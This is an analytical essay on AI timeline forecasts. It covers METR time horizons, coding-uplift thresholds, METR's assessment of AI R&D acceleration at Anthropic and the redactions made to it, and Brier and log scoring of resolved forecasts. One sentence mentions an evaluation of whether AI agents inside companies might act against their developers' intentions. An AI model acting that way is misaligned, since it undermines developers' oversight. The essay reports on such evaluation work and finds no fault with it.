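Opus 4.6 brought Kokotajlo's date forward twice, once through its measured horizon and once because the model impressed him enough to lower his requirement. Counting both is reasonable if using the model taught him something that METR's tasks don't measure. If he was impressed by the same programming skill that METR had measured, he counted the same evidence twice.

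Programmers rarely work on a single task for a year without help, but some of the length of a one-year requirement can serve as an allowance for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work. People disagree about how large that allowance should be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. According to Naam, extrapolations of METR's trend give 80% horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

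With a four-month doubling time, a constant 33-fold gap delays a forecast by 20 months. A forecaster who sets the threshold at a year-long horizon may already have allowed for most of that gap. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the allowance will have to keep growing, so no fixed threshold on METR's scale will be enough.

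### Coding uplift

The August update tried to replace the weak threshold with better ones. Lifland and colleagues say the method they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. With an uplift of U today, a threshold of V and a doubling time of D, the wait is

D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

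Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20x. The doubling time applies to the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, so the gain starts at 1. It reaches 4, an uplift of 5x, after two doublings, or 10 months. It reaches 19, an uplift of 20x, after 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028.

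The next table changes one of his three numbers at a time.

| Change | Wait for the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None (2x now, 5 months, 20x needed) | 21 months |
| Threshold of 32x | 25 months |
| Threshold of 100x | 33 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 42 months |
| Uplift of 4x now | 13 months |
| Uplift of 1.2x now | 33 months |
| Uplift of 1.04x now | 44 months |

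The threshold matters less here than it did for time horizons. The full AI Futures Model uses 32x in the median case. Choosing that over 20x adds less than four months to the forecast, and choosing 100x adds a year.

Much of the uncertainty has moved to the present, including how much AI already helps people work. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, and an April survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4x. METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The Anthropic employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The forecast is especially sensitive to values near 1. Changing the uplift from 1.04x to 1.2x increases the gain fivefold, from 4% to 20%, and moves the date by nearly a year.

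The doubling time also depends heavily on the staff surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling 3.6 times, or once every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the last survey followed an unusually strong model. They argue that employees' bias doesn't affect the doubling time unless it has been growing. If everyone always reports twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles as often as the true one. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose five months, partly out of respect for two colleagues who thought growth was slower. The formula takes his estimate as a single number, although it combines survey data, a correction and deference to colleagues.

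The third way of setting the threshold uses revenue. Companies can measure revenue far more accurately than uplift, but nobody knows how much a company with an automated coder would earn. The trend is also too steep to continue for long. In April Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. Three more years at that rate would take it to $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's annual output.

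All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Lifland and colleagues found surprising and somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate models would be, because each method sets only one quantity, the effective compute required, and the rest of the forecast comes from the same model. The same people also chose the inputs to all three methods and knew what the earlier method had predicted.

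Agreement among the methods didn't produce agreement among the authors. Their overall forecasts in August, all of which assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible, were far apart:

| Author | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

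These three people work together, share their evidence and use the same model, but their medians span more than two years and their 90% dates span forty years. The spread comes from the values they put into the model, the weights they gave the three methods and the adjustments they made afterwards.

### The November update

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace implied an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x, which had had less than a 4% chance under the AI Futures Model. In November, Lifland and colleagues responded by estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several simpler methods and a modified version of the model.

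| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research uplift per point on Epoch's capabilities index, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
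| Uplift reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The first row uses the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations, each with different values for the unknown quantities. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate of 1.7x and took their median. This is a standard way to learn from data, but if the model isn't roughly right, those simulations may have matched the estimate for the wrong reasons.

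A surprise this large should also reduce trust in the model itself. Suppose a reader was 80% sure that the model was roughly right, and thought a 1.7x speed-up had a 4% chance if it was right and a 30% chance if it was wrong. The probability that the model was right and the speed-up happened is 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, and the probability that the model was wrong and the speed-up happened is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. After seeing the speed-up, her confidence in the model should fall to 0.032 / 0.092, or about 35%. She would then have little reason to rely on the February 2027 date, even if the calculation behind it was correct.

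Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusions. They also found that requiring the simulations to match one more estimate, a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, was enough to move the filtered date later, because that estimate implies slower growth than most of the surviving simulations had. The 1.7x estimate was uncertain too. If AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range for overall progress, its contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2x to 2.4x, and the low end would have been little surprise.

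The authors settled on 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. New data clearly drove this update more than a lowered bar did. But the data consisted of one organisation's estimate for one company, and at least three of the five rows in the table start from figures about Anthropic. The authors still had to judge how far to trust a model that had just failed.

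### The dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil

Later that month, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how soon they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that it soon surpasses every human expert. Patel summarised Kokotajlo's position as an above 50% chance of this happening before 2029, and Erdil's as around 20%. Erdil himself said "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years.

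They differ mainly on a software-only singularity, in which a company has a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data, but its AIs find ways to use them more efficiently. This produces better AIs, which find further improvements. But the easy improvements run out first, so progress speeds up if the AIs get better faster than the remaining problems get harder, and slows down otherwise.

If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 27 months. If each later doubling instead takes 20% more time, they take 156 months. The first two doublings would take 10.8 months in the first case and 13.2 in the second, which would be hard to distinguish with the available measurements. Zvi likewise says that when forecasting exponentials, small differences in acceleration can become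 dramatic differences in dates.

Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in the explosive case. Kokotajlo thinks companies are close to automating AI research completely, with 2027 slightly more likely than not, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expects the remaining weaknesses of current AI, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear quickly after that. Neither man took his estimate from a model. A model that included this feedback would need a value for how quickly research gets harder, and they disagree about how to interpret the evidence on that value.

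According to Patel, both agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1, so Erdil would move from 20% to 50% if he saw something four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't. Such an observation could easily appear within a year. But the two differ greatly about what happens if there is no explosion soon. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In an earlier interview with Patel, he expected AGI to take another three decades, so he too has moved towards earlier dates.

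### What the models are good for

A published model lets critics see its assumptions, as a written scenario does, and also measure how much each one matters. Because *AI 2027* published its model, titotal could find that the starting horizon barely affected the result, which a reader of the scenario alone would not have noticed. The AI Futures Project also lets visitors to its website enter their own values, so someone who doubts the forecast can raise the threshold or slow the trend and see how far the date moves.

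The model's failure in November was also useful. It had assigned a probability to a speed-up of a given size by a given month, so everyone could see that the actual outcome was unlikely under its forecast. A forecaster relying on intuition might have told herself afterwards that she had half expected the news.

But people outside a project rarely do this work without being asked. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI models as thoroughly as others test climate and economic models, by challenging their main assumptions, publishing how much each input affects the result, and comparing predictions with outcomes. The first two can start now. For a timeline model, a simple check is often the most informative, which is to vary the threshold over the whole range that informed people consider plausible, keep everything else the same, and report all the dates.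 For Cotra's anchors, this would have produced dates decades apart. For coding uplift, the threshold would matter much less, and it would be more useful to measure how much AI speeds up programmers today.

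## Evidence held inside AI companies

AI companies hold the best data on how much AI speeds up AI research, and they publish only some of it. Forecasters who expect AGI soon rely heavily on the size of this speedup, because it shows how strong the feedback loop between AI and AI research already is. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) refers to economic models in which automated research takes months to make progress that would take many years at the current rate.

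Suppose AGI requires six more years of progress at the pace companies kept up before AI helped them much. If the pace today is p times as fast and doubles every year from now on, the progress after t years, counted in years at the old pace, is

p (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

The table shows how long it would take to make six years' worth of progress.

| Pace today | Wait if the pace stays the same (months) | Wait if the pace doubles every year (months) |
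|---|---|---|
| 1x | 72 | 28 |
| 1.3x | 55 | 25 |
| 2x | 36 | 19 |
| 3x | 24 | 15 |

Not knowing whether the current pace is 1.3x or 3x makes the date of AGI uncertain by two and a half years if the pace stays the same, but by only ten months if it keeps doubling. In the second case, whether the doubling will continue matters more than the current pace. Forecasters need measurements from inside the companies to estimate the current pace, and measurements from several dates to judge whether it will keep doubling.

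Sarma and colleagues call how much AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They recognize that a company might withhold its figures because of concerns about competitors, regulators and its reputation. But they expect outsiders' estimates based on indirect signs to be far less reliable.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

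METR's list of what it saw, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in training, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, lines of code, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided some topics for the same reason.

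METR's main measurement compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The headline estimate is a judgement of roughly 2x, and anything from 1.3x to 3x would be unsurprising. Most of the METR staff on the project reached this estimate after weighing everything they had seen, but some disagreed.

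METR's estimate of a 1.9x acceleration depends on which models it counts. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Someone working only from public scores would have missed part of the acceleration. Other ways of doing the analysis gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR got only 1.4x when it included models from all developers.

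The 1.4x figure raises a problem with the baseline, because an error in the earlier rate of improvement changes the ratio even if the recent rate is correct. Suppose Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9. If the early scores were misleading and the models had really been improving by 13.5 points a year before that date, the ratio would be 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low. Its other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' models could distort the comparison.

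Earlier in the year, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed explanations for a jump in Anthropic's scores other than a lasting acceleration. The company had been behind on Epoch's index and might simply have caught up. Or it might have used an unusually large amount of computation on one model, which brings future progress forward but can't be repeated at the same rate. METR had the training records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which outsiders could only have guessed. METR is less sure whether Anthropic was catching up, and it lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

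The estimate could also be too high because AECI consists of well-specified tasks with results that are easy to check, unlike much research. On the other hand, METR may have given too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen again recently.

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration rests on weaker evidence than the 1.9x figure. METR had excluded training compute, and employees' accounts were consistent with AI doubling the pace. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If causes multiply, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74x, which is close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used to derive their 2027 date. METR says more cautiously that AI probably accounts for a majority of the acceleration. A bare majority would make AI's contribution about 2^0.5, or 1.4x.

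### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic gave METR access on the condition that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose both that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

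Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable worry for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too quickly, though a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing.

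METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Publishing everything would therefore not have settled the matter, though it would have let people with other assumptions try to interpret the evidence themselves.

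The redactions most limit forecasts of whether the pace will keep rising. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so forecasters outside the company have METR's tentative conclusion but can't find out which details might overturn it.

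Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR was assessing whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. A competitor would learn much more from an explanation of how Anthropic got faster.

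### Staff estimates and the productivity trial

The largest estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from employees. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

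METR had learned from its own randomised trial in 2025 to distrust such answers. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task, so the programmers couldn't save AI for the tasks where it would look best. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

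The programmers thought their tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119% as long. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 and mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

The 19% slowdown doesn't describe current tools, because the trial used AI from early 2025 and the best models' time horizons grew about twelvefold over the following year. The participants also knew their software extremely well, so they had less to gain from AI help than most programmers would.

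METR's follow-up study, which put uplift at 1.04x to 1.2x, lacked data on some tasks as well as on the developers who wouldn't join. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers in the study held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't help with the other six. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 16 with it, an uplift of 1.25x. If she withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it, and the measured uplift is only 1.08x.

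METR thinks the bias is limited because it seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but expects it to get worse as the tools improve. The study probably also has little data on the people who use AI most, who matter most for forecasting timelines.

Neither study supplies a correction for the Slack polls. Dividing by 1.5 would turn 12x into 8x, but nobody has shown that the error stays the same as the tools improve. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's formal survey of model use provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

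It is also unclear what an employee means by 12x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the earlier claim of 4x strictly: the company would have to be indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour without AI. The post's author considered this very unlikely. If he came to believe it, his median for an automated coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. An employee could honestly report 12x for just the work she hands to AI, some of which she would not otherwise have done, without claiming a speedup that meets this definition.

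Even a real gain in researchers' productivity speeds up research by less than the gain itself, because researchers also need computers to run experiments, and AI assistance doesn't multiply those. If progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, for example, a company needs staff who are four times as productive to double its pace. Lifland and colleagues also stress that a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress is much more than a 1.7x gain in employees' productivity. Under the square-root assumption, that acceleration would require a 2.9x productivity gain.

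Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions. In a July note, METR (2026) started from an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economics formula (Cobb–Douglas) gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83x. Allowing for AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code lowers this to between 2.33x and 2.66x. But AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and some of that code may have little value. If useful output has grown only fourfold, the uplift is 2x, and if it has only doubled, the uplift is 1.4x. METR says that internal data from Anthropic could settle at least part of this uncertainty.

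### Whether the companies' figures conflict

Anthropic published its own figures in a risk report in August and, in September, in a post on the pace of AI development and in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Next to METR's estimates and the polls, they look inconsistent:

| Figure | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Slack polls, October | Employees' own productivity, as they see it | About 12x |
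| METR's July note | Researchers' productivity, inferred from code | 2.3x to 2.8x, if the code is as useful as before |
| Anthropic's September post | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Speed-up of research due to AI | Significant, but below 2x |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Acceleration due to AI | No sustained doubling |
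| METR's assessment, November | Growth in benchmark scores, from all causes | 1.9x |

Most of these numbers are compatible. The system card denies a doubling due to AI, while METR's doubling includes other causes. METR's guess about AI's share implies that AI contributed about 1.7x.

The 26% is a share of work, not a speedup. If Claude did 26% of the research without taking any human time and people did the other 74% at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the rest. This fits what employees told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them rather than by working alone. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and a model might overrate work like its own. A constant bias couldn't produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change in how the models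 apply the categories could produce some of it.

The August risk report is harder to reconcile with the rest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

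METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, but it affected what the public read because Anthropic had reported the number by saying whether it was above or below a threshold.

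Anthropic's safety policy also has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further after the November assessment, writing in a remark quoted by Zvi that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

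In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system might not speed up a company's research much if checking its work takes up the time it saves. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

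In an essay that September, Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR studied a different company and mainly measured well-specified tasks. Its seemingly opposite finding and Naam's reading could both be right if AI is improving quickly at work that is easy to grade and slowly at the rest of research. In that case, a forecaster who extended Anthropic's benchmark scores to AGI would predict too early a date.

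### Incentives and embedded evaluators

Anthropic had reasons to want a high number. It was planning a public share sale later in November that could be the largest ever. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that call.

The company also had reasons to want a low figure. Crossing a threshold in its own safety policy leads to demands for stronger precautions, and publicly reporting acceleration draws regulators' attention. METR read the August report as erring on the low side. The motive is unclear, because a company that was only being cautious about an uncertain number might have written the same thing. Still, the low estimate is a reason not to assume that every company figure is inflated.

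METR isn't entirely independent of AI companies either. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from them, but it uses their models for free and can return only if they invite it. In its favour, it published a conclusion less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own report, and according to Zvi, its team hadn't expected to find much acceleration. People who change their minds after seeing private evidence are more convincing than people who find what they expected, but readers still can't tell whether the same evidence would have changed their own minds.

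Anthropic has since committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company. In ETV Bharat's report, McCandlish describes this as separate from METR's visit, which the company had begun to arrange earlier in the year. Evaluators with good access could compare a public report with its private version before publication. They could check that a trend includes the unreleased models and that nobody has picked the most flattering benchmark. If they stayed for a year, they could repeat their measurements every few months to find out whether the pace was still rising, which a single visit can hardly show.

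Evaluators could run a randomised trial on the company's researchers, if enough of them agreed to do some tasks without AI. But a trial of tasks lasting hours or days would not measure the pace of a whole company over a year. To learn how much of Anthropic's progress is due to AI, an evaluator would have to compare it with an Anthropic that had the same staff and computers but no AI. No such company exists, so any figure like METR's 80% will still depend partly on judgement, however many documents the evaluators read.

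Evaluators at one company would also learn little about the others, and the public would still depend on what each company allowed the evaluators to publish. Zvi endorses a stronger remedy from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then show the unredacted report to experts the company had not chosen.

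## Recent forecasts that have come due

Once a forecast's date has passed and the outcome is public, anyone can score it without a company's private data. Nobody can do this yet for the arrival of AGI, but since 2022 forecasters have answered many shorter-range questions about AI's test scores, earnings and mathematics. Most of the forecasts gathered by organised projects underestimated AI's progress, though the boldest public claims mostly overestimated it.

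### Scoring a probability

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecaster's probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − o)²

A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (The version that Mellers and colleagues used doubles these numbers.) The logarithmic score depends only on r, the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

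−ln r

Here too 0 is perfect, and an answer of 50% scores 0.69, but scores have no upper limit. Someone who gives an event no chance scores infinity if it happens.

Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p. The Brier score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when p equals q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest when p equals q. Some scoring rules reward exaggeration. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, someone who believed 60% would expect to score 0.48 by reporting 60% and a better 0.40 by reporting 100%.

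In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. One question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities for that outcome, from which readers can calculate the scores using the scoring formulas.

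| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score if no AI had won gold | 0.0005 | 0.007 |

The experts gave gold almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their Brier score is only slightly better. The logarithmic score separates the two groups more clearly, which makes it useful when people disagree about whether something has a 2% or a 9% chance.

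For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that superforecasters averaged 0.081 on a large set of questions and the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. A forecaster who scored 0.081 on 37 questions and 0.95 on a 38th would average 0.104, so one such miss would leave her slightly behind GPT-4.5. The miss wouldn't prove that she was badly calibrated, because about two in every hundred events she considers 2.3% likely should happen.

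### The 2022 tournament

When the institute published its follow-up, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. These included the olympiad question and questions on three AI benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The next table gives the forecast probabilities for the results AI achieved, with Brier scores that treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

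| Question | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |

Both groups did worse on all four questions than someone who had answered 50% every time. If the four events were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But they weren't independent, because better language models raised every score. If instead any AI good enough for olympiad gold would also have reached the three benchmark scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four misses may therefore mostly reflect one surprise,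 that language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected. The forecasters had stopped updating their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their errors about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Their better AI scores may owe as much to optimism about their own subject as to knowledge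 of it, though different experts answered the two sets of questions.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits simple rules. For AI, assuming no change would have been very inaccurate.

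### Forecasts of 2025

A different crowd did much better on 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media, most of them early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of that year. (Figures in brackets include OpenAI's o3 model, which the organisers added some weeks after the survey opened.)

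| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% (72%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
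| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right. The only clear overestimate, for SWE-bench Verified, may be due more to flaws in the test than to the forecasters' judgment. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had kept scores near 80%, because the estimates it had seen put the error rate at 5–10%. But in a later audit, OpenAI found faults in problems that make up about 16% of the benchmark. An AI that failed all of those and solved everything else would score about 84%, below the 88% that the forecasters expected.

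The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, but correcting it still leaves the forecast too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8 times. Tripling from the correct end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

### LEAP's questions and Todd's comparison

Most of the LEAP panel's questions in the next table don't close until the end of 2026, but several forecasts were already too low well before then. Todd, who had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, joined the panel in August 2025 and published his answers beside the other panelists'.

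| Question | Panel's median forecast | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly below his | 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | Experts 14% | 23% | 33% or 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
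| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $225 billion for the leading companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | About 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |

Epoch AI corrected many FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so part of the jump in scores from 40% to 94% may come from the corrections, although they could hardly account for all of it.

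Two sources give different results for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had expected that score at the end of 2030. Todd gives 53% for 2025. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 53% would be eight. The experts' forecast of 14%, or about two problems, was clearly too low, but a difference of three problems on one test is weak evidence about AI in general.

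Todd says AI had already reached the panel's three-hour forecast for METR's time horizon in April. METR published that measurement on 8 May, near the end of the panel's survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. At 3 hours 6 minutes, it was still below the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts. Both groups have probably underestimated this too, since the horizon had doubled since the survey opened in April. But METR's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models well, so their horizon may never be known precisely.

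Counting results before the deadline also makes it more likely that forecasts will seem too low. Revenue can pass a $90 billion forecast months early, but a forecast that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Todd's forecast of $225 billion may be too high, and nobody will know until the end of the year. The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its questions have closed. Its forecasts erred in both directions, though the largest errors, on revenue and cybersecurity, came from underestimating AI.

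In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For his own formal forecasts, three results fell within his range and two were well above it. He graded himself on questions he picked for the article, but his figures for the panel broadly agree with the institute's own.

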